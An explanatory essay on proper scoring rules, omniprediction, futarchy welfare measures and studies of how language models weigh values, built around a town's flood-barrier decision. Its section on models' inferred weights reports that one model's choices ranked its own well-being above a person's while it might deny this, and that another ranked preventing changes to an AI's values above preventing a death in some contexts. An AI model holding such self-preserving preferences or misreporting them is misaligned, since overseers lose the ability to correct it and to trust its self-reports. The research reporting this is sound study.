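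Suppose a resident will risk up to $20 for the chance to win $80 if the town floods. Let $p$ be her probability of a flood, and let $k$ be how much an extra dollar is worth to her after a flood compared with an extra dollar in a dry year. At her limit,

$$80kp = 20(1-p).$$

We can't tell from the bet alone how likely she thinks a flood is. If a dollar is worth the same to her with or without a flood ($k = 1$), she thinks the chance is 20%. If it is worth twice as much after a flood, because she would have repairs to pay for, she thinks the chance is 11%. If it is worth half as much, because the shops would be shut, she thinks the chance is 33%.

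More bets of the same kind won't separate a person's beliefs from their values when the value of a result depends on the state, which economists call *state-dependent utility*. A rational person chooses the option with the highest total of $p(s)u(x,s)$ across the states, where $p(s)$ is the probability of state $s$ and $u(x,s)$ is the utility of result $x$ in that state. If we replace $p(s)$ with any other probabilities $p'(s)$ that are above zero in the same states, and replace $u(x,s)$ with $u(x,s)\,p(s)/p'(s)$, every total stays the same. Even a complete record of the person's choices would therefore fit both sets of beliefs.

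Jeffrey compared betting odds to a mercury thermometer, which is reliable only within a certain range, and noted the usual advice to keep stakes small compared with the bettor's wealth. Keeping stakes small addresses people's reluctance to risk large sums but not state-dependent utility, because even a single dollar can be worth more after a flood.

Payments based on a proper scoring rule have the same weakness. Suppose a local adviser thinks the chance of a flood is 12%, loses money in proportion to the Brier score, and would find each dollar twice as valuable after a flood. The adviser's best report is

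$$\frac{2 \times 0.12}{2 \times 0.12 + 0.88} \approx 21\%.$$

Residents who buy flood contracts as insurance could likewise push a market price above the real chance of a flood, although outsiders with no property in the town would profit by selling. An AI model trained directly on Brier scores doesn't have this particular problem, because a point of score counts the same in training whether or not the town floods.

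### How a scoring rule weighs mistakes

A scoring rule also has to determine how much each mistake matters. For example, a household that receives a flood warning can move its belongings upstairs, which costs a fraction $c$ of the loss it would prevent. The household should move them if the chance of a flood, $p$, is greater than $c$.

Its *regret* is how much worse it does than a household that knew what would happen:

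| | Flood | No flood |
|---|---|---|
| Protects | 0 | $c$ |
| Doesn't protect | $1-c$ | 0 |

Now suppose households differ, and every value of $c$ from 0 to 1 is equally common. They all receive the forecast $p$, so those with $c$ below $p$ protect themselves. If no flood comes, the average regret is

$$\int_0^p c\,dc = \frac{p^2}{2}.$$

If a flood comes, the regret falls on the households that didn't protect themselves:

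$$\int_p^1 (1-c)\,dc = \frac{(1-p)^2}{2}.$$

In both cases, this is exactly half the Brier score. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) omits the factor of one half when stating the result, although its table of costs implies it. The omission doesn't affect how forecasters rank.

Other weights give other rules. If a household counts in proportion to $1/(c(1-c))$, those with very cheap or very expensive protection count most. The same two integrals then become

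$$\int_0^p \frac{dc}{1-c} = -\ln(1-p) \quad\text{and}\quad \int_p^1 \frac{dc}{c} = -\ln p.$$

The *log score* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. It grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

In *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989), the statistician Mark Schervish showed that, apart from some technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events is a weighted combination of such decisions, and that any set of nonnegative weights produces a proper rule. Flores and colleagues trace the integral that expresses this combination to work from 1966, and credit Schervish with recognising it as a sum over decisions with different costs.

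In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, Levinstein (2017) concludes that the right scoring rule for a person depends on the decisions they expect to face. The difference between a 1% and a 0.01% chance that your house will burn down matters because it affects how much you would pay for insurance. For rain, you probably only need to know whether the chance is above or below about 50%.

### Why rankings of forecasters depend on the weights

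Suppose half of a set of questions concern events with a 2% chance and the other half concern events with a 50% chance. Forecaster A gives 2% and 60%, while forecaster B gives 0.1% and 50%. The table compares them with a forecaster who knows the real chances:

| | Extra Brier penalty | Extra log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.0050 | 0.0102 |
| Forecaster B | 0.0002 | 0.0205 |

B has the better Brier score and A has the better log score. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that it isn't uncommon for proper scoring rules to produce different rankings.

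The disagreement arises because the two forecasters' mistakes hurt different households. A household that can prevent a $10,000 loss for $100 should do so when the risk is 2%. If it relies on B, it will skip the protection and lose $200 on average. A household that would have to pay $5,500 to prevent the same loss shouldn't do so when the risk is 50%. If it relies on A, it will buy the protection and spend $500 more than the average loss it prevents. Which forecaster is better therefore depends on which kind of household matters more or is more common.

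AI systems and superforecasters nearly tie on ForecastBench, whose index is based on the Brier score and so reflects one way of weighting errors. A rule that gave more weight to errors on small probabilities might separate them, in either direction. Training with such a rule could also change what models learn. If the true risk is 2%, forecasting 0.1% adds less than 0.0004 to the expected Brier penalty, so training on Brier scores provides little signal for improving a model's forecasts of rare disasters.

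Accuracy, the share of yes-or-no answers that are correct, is a cruder measure. Flores and colleagues show that using it amounts to fixing $c$ at one half, which treats a false alarm as exactly as bad as a missed flood. A system that always answered "no flood" would be 88% accurate in towns with a 12% risk. Flores and colleagues also used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024, and found that accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two of them. Fewer than 15% of papers used proper scoring rules such as the Brier score.

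Flores and colleagues suggest averaging regret over only the values of $c$ that users could plausibly have. Doctors deciding whether to do a biopsy might use 5% to 20%, for example. If the households in the example all had values between 0.5% and 5%, forecaster A would win outright, because its error at 60% wouldn't affect any of their decisions. Choosing the range requires a judgment about the stakes, but so does using the usual Brier score, though most people who use it don't notice.

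*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) scores AI agents' stated confidence using a family of weights proportional to $c^{\alpha-1}(1-c)^{\beta-1}$. Setting both parameters to 1 gives the Brier score, up to scale. With $\alpha$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 4, a forecaster who says 0% when the event happens gets four times the penalty of one who says 100% when it doesn't. A town that considers missed floods worse than false alarms could use a rule like this.

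Honest forecasts still don't depend on the weights, because even the lopsided rule is proper. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) point out in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that a researcher can therefore collect probabilities under one proper rule and score them under another without misinterpreting them. Decisions, however, make sense only relative to the stakes people had in mind. Of 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in people's decisions with AI predictions, only 10 gave participants enough information to work out the best decision.

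So the town can take forecasts from a Brier-scored contest and rescore them with its own weights. It can also compare the forecasters' regret separately at each value of $c$. If one forecaster does at least as well as another at every value, it will score at least as well under every proper rule, and the town won't need to choose weights to rank the two.

### One forecaster for people with different values

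The best formal case for separating predictions from values comes from computer science, where researchers have asked when one set of forecasts can serve people who weigh mistakes differently. A *loss function* represents each person's value weights by specifying how bad each action is under each outcome.

The best single guess often depends on how errors are scored. Suppose a storm has a 40% chance of doing no damage and a 60% chance of doing between 80 and 100 million in damage, with every figure in that range equally likely. A guess of 54 million minimizes the expected squared error, while a guess of about 83 million minimizes the expected absolute error. Someone who knows the full probabilities can calculate both guesses, but Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, use a similar example to show that someone who knows only one of the guesses can't calculate the other.

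Real forecasters don't know the full probabilities, so Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, ask for something weaker called *decision calibration*. Let $\hat p(X)$ be the forecast for a case $X$, $\delta$ a rule that turns forecasts into actions, and $\ell$ the loss. The forecasts are decision calibrated for a set of losses and rules if, for all of them,

$$E[\ell(\hat Y, \delta(\hat p(X)))] = E[\ell(Y, \delta(\hat p(X)))],$$

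where $Y$ is the real outcome and $\hat Y$ is an imaginary outcome drawn from the forecast. In other words, people who use the forecasts lose as much on average as the forecasts imply they will.

Say a household could lose $10,000 in a flood and often receives a 12% forecast. If protection costs $2,000, it should do nothing and expect to lose $1,200 on average each time. If floods follow only 4% of these forecasts, its average loss will be $400. Doing nothing was still the right choice, but the household budgeted for too large a loss. A neighbour who faces the same risk and can buy protection for $500 will wrongly buy it, paying $500 to prevent an average loss of $400. Decision calibration rules out both problems. People can accurately predict their average loss, and they can't reduce it by using the forecasts as if they had some other loss function in the set.

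Fully calibrated forecasts give these guarantees to everyone, but the data they need grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes, such as a dozen levels of damage. Zhao and colleagues show that the data requirement grows much more slowly if users choose among a limited number of actions. Their method improved decisions based on image classifiers, including one for skin lesions.

These guarantees hold only on average and can be weak. Suppose half the households in a region live by a steep river and face a 20% chance of a flood, while the rest face a 4% chance. A forecaster who tells everyone 12% is calibrated. If protection costs 10 and a flood costs 100, every household will protect itself, at a cost of 10 each. Under a simple rule that only households by the river protect themselves, the average cost would be 7, including expected flood losses.

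An *omnipredictor* has to match simple rules like this one. Gopalan and colleagues define it relative to a set of losses and a set $\mathcal{C}$ of competing rules. For every loss $\ell$ in the set, there must be a way $k_\ell$ of turning the forecast $f(x)$ into an action such that

$$E[\ell(y, k_\ell(f(x)))] \le \min_{h \in \mathcal{C}} E[\ell(y, h(x))] + \varepsilon.$$

Training doesn't use the loss. A user applies it afterwards, treating the forecast roughly as the true probability. In the example, forecasts of 20% and 4% are enough, and give the household above an average cost of 7. If protection costs 15, the average is 9.5, compared with 12 for a household relying on the 12% forecast.

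Gopalan and colleagues get this result from *multicalibration*, which requires forecasts to be calibrated within many overlapping groups as well as overall. They prove it for a broad range of convex losses, roughly those where the penalty grows at a steady or increasing rate as the error grows. Multicalibration alone doesn't guarantee the result for other losses. According to *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023), later work achieved omniprediction for non-convex losses under different conditions. That paper also allows the loss to depend on the individual, so a flood could count for more if the resident can't walk. *Panprediction* (2025) extends the guarantee to many tasks as well as many losses.

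The best methods used to add randomness to their forecasts, so two identical houses could receive different flood risks. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) presents a method that removes the randomness without needing substantially more data. Halving the error now takes roughly four times as many cases. In one earlier method without randomness, part of the data requirement grew about a thousandfold each time the error was halved.

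One forecaster can serve only a limited range of values. In *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond*, Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026) study forecasters who make $T$ predictions in sequence and must do well whatever happens. They prove that no forecaster can do this for every proper loss between 0 and 1, even when there are only two competing rules. For some loss and sequence of events, the forecaster will do worse than the better rule by at least $T/12$ on average, or at least $1/12$ per forecast, however large $T$ is. This happens because such losses can jump at any threshold, and the threshold that matters may become clear only after the events.

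The same paper also shows that one forecaster can keep the total shortfall to roughly $T^{1/3}$ for all *mixable* proper losses at once, a class that includes the Brier and log scores. That is a tiny fraction of $T$ when there are many forecasts. If users name a limited list of bounded losses in advance, the total shortfall grows with about the square root of $T$. A weather service could therefore serve households with very different stakes, particularly if it knew roughly what those stakes were.

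These results don't apply directly to the barrier because they assume that a user's action changes the loss but not the chance of the event. That is true of moving furniture upstairs but not of building a barrier. The town would need a separate forecast for each option, and couldn't score the forecast for the option it rejected. The guarantees also cover only losses that depend on the outcome being forecast. A flood forecaster can serve residents who disagree about how bad floods are, but it can't help a resident who cares about the wetland's birds unless somebody decides to forecast what happens to the birds too.

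## What accuracy scores miss about weighing values

Suppose an adviser's forecasts are good enough for every resident to use. The council still needs a value for the wetland, and it may be tempted to take that from the adviser too, by asking for a recommendation. Here are three advisers who would give one:

| Adviser | Flood risk without barrier | Flood risk with barrier | Value of wetland ($w$) | Advice |
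|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 2% | 1 million | Build |
| B | 12% | 2% | 10 million | Don't build |
| C | 20% | 2% | 1 million | Build |

The real risk is 12% without a barrier and 2% with one. A and B make the same forecasts, so they get the same score on every question that resolves, yet they give opposite advice. C exaggerates the risk without a barrier, which adds 0.0064 to its average Brier penalty in towns that don't build one.

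If the town values the wetland at 1 million, A and C correctly advise building, which costs 9 million on average, while following B costs 12 million. If the town tossed a coin to choose between A and B, the two best forecasters, it would lose 1.5 million more on average than if it hired C, the worst.

C's error would matter to other towns, because a town that combined C's forecasts with its own $w$ would build whenever it valued the wetland below 12 million, although the correct limit is 4 million. The council can rely on B's forecasts if it ignores B's recommendation and supplies its own $w$. It must then weigh the values well itself, and forecasting scores don't measure whether it does.

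### What weighing involves

Before choosing a number for $w$, somebody has to notice whose interests are at stake. Suppose the barrier would push water towards a village downstream, raising its flood risk from 5% to 8%, and a flood there would cost 50 million. That adds 1.5 million to the expected cost of building, so the town should now build only if $w$ is below 2.5. An adviser who overlooked the village could forecast the town's floods perfectly and still wrongly advise a council with $w$ at 3 to build.

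People may also weigh fairness against total cost. Suppose one route for the barrier costs 9 million, shared among all taxpayers, and another costs 8.5 million but ruins four farming families who get no compensation. Many people would still choose the first because it seems fairer, not because they have miscalculated the totals.

Some people also think certain things shouldn't be traded at all. A council might refuse to dig up a graveyard for the barrier, however much money this saved, and so rule out some routes before comparing the costs of the others.

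Finally, the council may be unsure of its own values. Suppose there is a 70% chance that, on reflection, it would value the wetland at 1 million, and a 30% chance that it would value it at 10 million. The average is 3.7 million, so building looks slightly better, with an expected cost of 11.7 million against 12 million for not building. But if the council could learn which value it would settle on before deciding, it would build in the first case and not in the second, at an average cost of 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 12 = 9.9 million. Spending up to 1.8 million on further deliberation would therefore be worthwhile, especially as nobody can restore the wetland afterwards. This calculation treats doubt about values like doubt about rainfall, which some people would dispute.

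### Can voters settle it in advance?

A defender of futarchy can reply that voters settle all these matters when they approve the welfare measure. The formula can include the village, the farmers and the graveyard, so traders need no opinion about any of them.

The formula could be detailed, since Hanson sees no reason to omit anything that contributes substantially to welfare just because the available measurements are noisy. In a footnote, Hanson gives sample weights for outsiders: 10% for any person anywhere, and 50% for allies, possible children and likely migrants. If the villagers count at 10%, their extra 1.5 million of expected damage counts as 0.15 million, and the town should build if $w$ is below 3.85. If they count as allies, the limit is 3.25. A council with $w$ at 3.5 would therefore build under the 10% weight but not under the 50% weight.

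So the vote has to carry a great deal, and the result may depend on how people vote. In *Ways to Choose A Futarchy Welfare Measure*, Hanson lists several methods besides having legislators edit a formula:

- Add up the market value of a nation's land, other assets and citizenships, which people could buy and sell. The nation would then act like an apartment complex trying to maximise its net rents.
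- Repeatedly show a random citizen two packages of measured results, ask which is better, and fit a formula that predicts the answers.
- Have every citizen submit a complete formula, and combine them.
- Ask all citizens each year how well their lives have gone, on a scale from 0 to 1, and add up the answers. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle proposed this one.

The first method would count the wetland only as far as it affected what people would pay for property and citizenship, and the last only as far as its loss changed how residents rated their lives. The IMF's *The search continues for a better gauge of prosperity than GDP alone* (2021) criticises relying on life satisfaction alone because, like GDP, it gives only a partial picture of well-being. According to the think-tank paper *GDP and its Enemies* (2010), when the French president asked a commission led by the economist Joseph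 Stiglitz for better measures, it proposed several instead of one. Using several measures is sensible for informing a public debate, but a futarchy needs one number. If a policy improves health and worsens inequality, somebody has to choose how much weight each gets before the markets can be used to approve or reject it.

Absolute limits are also hard to express as penalties. If the measure subtracts 50 points for digging up a graveyard, a plan that does so will still pass if it adds 51 points elsewhere. Raising the penalty to a million points would stop that plan. But it would also stop plans with only a one in 10,000 chance of disturbing a grave by accident, since that risk would subtract 100 points on average. A constitutional ban, which Hanson's design allows, handles such cases better than a formula does.

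Hanson admits in *Futarchy vs. Predictocracy* that legislators would define welfare imperfectly, for the same reasons they make errors today. But in *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, a reply to the critic Sunil Suri, he argues that a reform doesn't have to solve every problem, such as getting people to vote well on values, as long as it doesn't make the unsolved ones worse.

This is a fair defence against the charge that futarchy is no better than what we have, but futarchy could make the problem worse. Today a legislator can vote against a bill for a reason that nobody has written down. Under futarchy, the bill passes if it raises the measure. Hanson's veto market, which uses next year's definition of welfare, would catch some of these bills if traders expect the legislature to notice the omission and fix it within a year.

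Revising the measure has drawbacks too. Each bet pays according to the definition in force when the bill came up, so every revision adds another kind of asset that stays in circulation until officials have measured everything it depends on. Hanson gives this as a reason to limit how often the measure changes. Revision also comes too late to prevent some losses. If residents decide in 2040 that the wetland was worth 8 million, they can change the formula, but the barrier will already have been built.

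### When the measure becomes a target

People who want a policy approved have a reason to look for gaps in the measure. If the town measures the wetland by its area of standing water, a contractor could propose draining the marsh and digging a larger concrete-lined pond, which would raise the measure but drive the birds away. Traders who price this proposal accurately will help it pass, because they make money by predicting the measure. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

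Suri raised this objection, and Hanson replied that every system has some measure that determines who wins, such as votes in a democracy, which politicians game. Hanson is right that no system escapes the problem, but some measures are easier to exploit than others. Voters can punish the council for the concrete pond even if they never thought to forbid it, while a formula would keep rewarding the council until somebody changed the formula.

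Bettors can also pressure the people who measure outcomes. Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) describes the case of Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent who reported in March that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Jerusalem. More than $14 million had been bet on a Polymarket question that his report would help settle. Bettors asked him to change the report, circulated a fake screenshot in which he appeared to agree, and finally threatened his life. The people who count the wetland's birds for a futarchy would need protection from anyone betting on the count.

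### Goods that resist a single scale

In the reply to Suri, Hanson also makes the more basic claim that, under standard decision theory, anyone who wants to act consistently has to collapse all their values into a single scale. So whether the town can agree on one measure is beside the point, because any consistent way of deciding needs one.

Some philosophers think that certain goods can't be ranked on one scale. Imagine a councillor who can save either the wetland or a medieval chapel, and who can't say that either is better. A 10,000 grant for the wetland doesn't make it the better option for her, as it would if she thought the two were exactly equal. If neither option is better and they aren't equal, no pair of numbers can represent her view.

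A sceptic can answer that the person choosing does have numbers and is only unsure of them. If her estimate of the chapel's value could be wrong by a million, another 10,000 wouldn't settle her choice. It is hard to tell from her choices whether she is unsure of her numbers or has none.

She might give up the wetland with its grant for the chapel, since she doesn't rank either above the other, and then give up the chapel for the wetland without the grant, ending up with something plainly worse than she started with. She can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. So people can avoid self-defeating choices like these without a complete ranking, and Hanson's claim is stronger than it needs to be.

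His markets need a complete ranking, though, because each price has to be a single number, while a human council can work with a range. If the council thinks any value from 5 to 8 million is reasonable for the wetland, it shouldn't build, because every value in that range is above 4 million. If its range is 2 to 7 million, the forecasts don't settle the matter, and the council has to decide some other way, perhaps by a vote. An adviser who reports only "$w$ = 4.5, don't build" hides how close the decision was.

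### Weights inferred from language models' choices

Hanson's idea of showing citizens random pairs of results is close to how researchers study the values of language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes and required them to answer "A" or "B" to show which they would prefer. The researchers also swapped the order of each pair to cancel any preference for the first option. They fitted a utility for each outcome, with some random variation, so that the gaps between utilities predicted how often a model would choose one outcome over another.

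The larger models chose quite coherently. For the largest, the chance of a cycle, in which a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, fell below 1%. But the models had to choose every time, so the results don't show whether a model ranks two goods equally or, like the councillor, doesn't rank them at all.

To get exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues varied the quantities. For each good they fitted the curve $U(N) = a \ln N + b$, where $N$ is the number of units, such as lives saved. If two countries' curves share the same $a$, then one life in Japan is worth as much as

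$$N = e^{(b_{\text{Japan}} - b_{\text{US}})/a}$$

lives in the United States. For GPT-4o, $N$ was about 10. The model's choices also put its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, although it may deny having such preferences when asked directly.

These rates are less precise than they look. The rate depends exponentially on the gap between the two curves, so if the gap were 20% larger or smaller, the rate would be about 16 or 6 instead of 10. The prompt also presented each option as an observation about the world and asked which implied state the model preferred, so the answers may partly reflect the model's beliefs about what each observation implied.

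A larger problem is that the weights change with the task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with five models and 50 outcomes, asking each question on its own and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models, which could reason before choosing, kept almost the same overall rankings across contexts (average correlation 0.96), so saving lives stayed above receiving money. But for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. The value of a human life in money varied by a factor of about 1.9.

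If an adviser's value for the wetland varied by a factor of 2.47, it could be 2.5 million in a news article and 6.2 million in a school essay, on opposite sides of the town's limit of 4 million. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, for two when writing a video script, and for none in the other contexts. Trhlik and colleagues can't tell whether a context changes a model's preferences or only its prediction of what the user wants to read, but the user gets different advice either way.

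Models' tradeoffs also vary with the language of the question. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) asked six models how much money they would accept on a user's behalf for an inconvenience such as a delay. Asking in a language other than English usually raised the amount, in some cases a hundredfold. Llama accepted as little as €1 to €10 in English, but nothing below €1,000 in Chinese.

Faulty measurement could explain some of this instability, but probably not all of it. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested its method by training an open model to have a known attitude to risk, and the method accurately recovered that attitude from choices the model hadn't seen in training. When the researchers applied the method to several models, the models' choices on economic matters were coherent, and the main failures came from features of the question that should not have mattered.

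It is also unclear how well these weights predict what models do outside such tests. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings for seven models, and these rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of choices held back from the fitting. The paper then used the rankings in behavioural experiments, and its subtitle refers to a "utility-behavior gap".

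### When written principles conflict

Developers might try to set how a model weighs values by writing it down. Companies train models on documents of principles, often called constitutions or specifications. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested how far such documents settle hard cases. They generated more than 300,000 requests that each set two reasonable values against each other. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats. Writing the paragraph would help the user, but honesty is a reason to hesitate.

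Twelve leading models answered the requests. One of them, Claude 4 Opus, also wrote a rubric for each request, which the researchers used to rate the answers on a seven-point scale from strongly opposing a value to strongly favouring it. The answers diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases. Claude models tended to prioritise ethical responsibility and Gemini models emotional depth, while OpenAI's models and Grok tended to prioritise efficiency. The requests were designed to be difficult, so these figures don't show how often models disagree in ordinary use.

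Zhang and colleagues, several of whom worked at Anthropic, then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification, the only detailed one public at the time. Where the models disagreed most, all five failed the check in 9.7% of cases, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. The cause was often a contradiction in the specification that left no fully acceptable answer. The three models that did the checking agreed only moderately on what complied (their kappa was 0.42, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement).

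More detailed rules would help with some of these cases. But instructing a model to respect autonomy and prevent harm doesn't specify how much autonomy to give up for a given gain in safety, just as a council that resolves to protect both homes and wildlife hasn't chosen $w$.

Medicine offers a test because its professionals face the same gap. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) presented 50 cases, each with two medically reasonable options, to 12 models and 25 US physicians. Each option promotes, violates or is neutral towards each of four values: autonomy, acting in the patient's interest, avoiding harm, and justice. In one case, holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily promotes the patient's interest and avoids harm, but violates autonomy and justice.

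The researchers estimated the weights $w_v$ that best explained each decision-maker's choices, using

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_v w_v \Delta_v,$$

where $p$ is the chance of picking the first option and $\Delta_v$ is how much better that option does on value $v$. Suppose discharging the psychiatric patient is neutral on all four values, and a doctor's weights are 1.5 for autonomy, 0.5 each for the patient's interest and avoiding harm, and 0.2 for justice. The right-hand side for the involuntary hold is −1.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.2 = −0.7, so the doctor would choose the hold about a third of the time.

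Eight of the 12 models had priorities within the range found among the physicians. The other four gave autonomy between 6.1% and 12.8% of the total weight, compared with 43.7% for the physicians as a group. This comparison stayed fairly similar when other physicians relabelled which values each option served, but only two of the 12 models kept the same ranking of the four values.

### Grading the reasoning

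Another approach is to judge how a model reasons about a dilemma instead of what it chooses. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. A criterion might require an answer to mention a particular person's interests. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, and a language model checks which ones each answer meets.

Fourteen models met an average of 81.1% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice. They did worst at combining considerations and justifying the trade-offs between them, which is the skill closest to weighing values. Their average on those criteria is 47.9% in the paper's results table but 41.5% in its text.

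Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that these scores understate what models can do. The experts had been asked for a full list of relevant points, but an essay about a dilemma doesn't need to mention them all. When Zhu and Lazar asked three leading models for lists of criteria instead, the lists covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the experts' points, while the same models' essays had scored 68% to 72%. The models' lists also contained many points that the experts' lacked. In addition, 44% of the experts' lists broke the benchmark's own rule about how general a criterion should be. Rewriting these lists raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

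This is good evidence that models can notice what is at stake. It is weaker evidence that they can weigh these things, because a list can include both the wetland and the flood without comparing them. A model with only 3 billion parameters covered 81.2% of the experts' points, so noticing them may not take much judgment.

*MoReBench* offers only indirect evidence on whether models that forecast well also weigh values well. Its scores had almost no correlation (−0.245 to 0.216) with users' ratings of chatbots or with results on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, but forecasting wasn't among the tests. With only about 14 models, the highest of these figures is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. The scores may also reflect style as much as skill, since smaller models often beat larger ones from the same company, apparently because they wrote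 out more of their reasoning.

More capable models do seem to weigh values more coherently, as Mazeika and colleagues found, but coherent weights can still be bad ones. In experiments by Trhlik and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and the small Llama model the least. A direct test would give the same models forecasting questions and value dilemmas, then compare the models' rankings on each. Researchers would first need an acceptable way to score answers to the dilemmas.

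### Four ways to mark the dilemmas

Expert ratings are the most familiar option, and they assume that experts know what good weighing looks like. They work best for faults that most experts would recognise, such as forgetting the village, and less well for the weights themselves. In nearly half of the cases that Chandak and colleagues used, neither option won more than 70% of the physicians' votes. *MoReBench* is designed not to favour either conclusion. When experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions, both sets scored about the same, so Advisers A and B could both get full marks.

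Consistency is easier to measure, because it needs no agreement about the right answer. A consistency test would catch an adviser that values the wetland differently in an essay than in a news article, but not adviser B, who says 10 million every time. The test also assumes that testers know which changes should make no difference. Chandak and colleagues found that rewording a case changed fewer than 9% of three models' choices, while reversing the ethically important details changed 23%. The gap is reassuring, but the models still gave the same answer to most of the reversed cases. Other facts may have justified this, or the models may have been consistent partly because they gave those details too little weight.

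The town could instead ask the affected people, but somebody would first have to decide who is affected and how to combine their answers. Suppose 60% of residents value the wetland at 1 million and 40% at 10 million. Most residents then favour the barrier, but the average value is 4.6 million, which is too high for building to be worthwhile. An adviser would agree with the majority by recommending the barrier and with the average by recommending against it. Counting the village could change both results, and the people who will live there in fifty years can't answer.

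People's first answers may also be careless or uninformed, so a better standard might be what they would think after hearing the evidence and one another's arguments. A citizens' assembly, with members chosen by lot, is meant to find this out. The method depends on discussion improving people's judgment rather than just moving it towards whoever speaks best or sets the agenda. Because assemblies are slow and expensive, it is tempting to simulate them. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated assembly, built from profiles in US census data, and found that this reduced its political bias and carried over to new questions. The result shows that developers can change how a model weighs values, but not that real citizens would have reached the same conclusions.

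### Should an AI adviser weigh at all?

The case against letting AI weigh values rests partly on how many people a single model can advise. When physicians split 55 to 45 over a treatment, patients who see different doctors get different advice and can ask for a second opinion. In tests by Chandak and colleagues, 11 of 12 models gave the same recommendation all ten times in at least half of the cases. If one such model advised everybody, a defensible minority view could become the only one patients heard. The models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did, but a patient usually consults only one model.

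Accuracy scores also don't measure accountability. Residents can vote out a council that undervalues a wetland, but not a model that does the same. They may not know what weight the model gave the wetland, since its choices can imply different weights in different contexts. As *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* points out, anyone who delegates an allocation to a model also gives authority to the preferences behind its choices.

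Advice that doesn't weigh values at all is incomplete and perhaps impossible, because even choosing which outcomes to forecast requires a judgment about what matters. Many users also have no council or assembly to weigh values for them. Someone choosing between two treatments tonight may be better off with a model's considered recommendation than with a table of probabilities, particularly if the model explains what would change that recommendation.

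The objections apply mainly to choosing the final weights, and an adviser can help with much of the rest. It can list the interests at stake, which is the task where the evidence for models' ability is strongest. It can report that the decision depends on whether $w$ is above or below 4 million, or 2.5 million if the village counts fully. It can also test the council's number. If the council sets $w$ at 3 million, the adviser can point out that it should be willing to let a developer drain the wetland for 3.5 million. If the council finds that offer outrageous, it has learned something about its values before making an irreversible choice.

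This help can still steer the decision, because the adviser chooses which interests to list and which comparisons to offer. The council should ask people along the river what the list leaves out, since neither a forecasting score nor a consistency check would reveal an interest that nobody mentioned.
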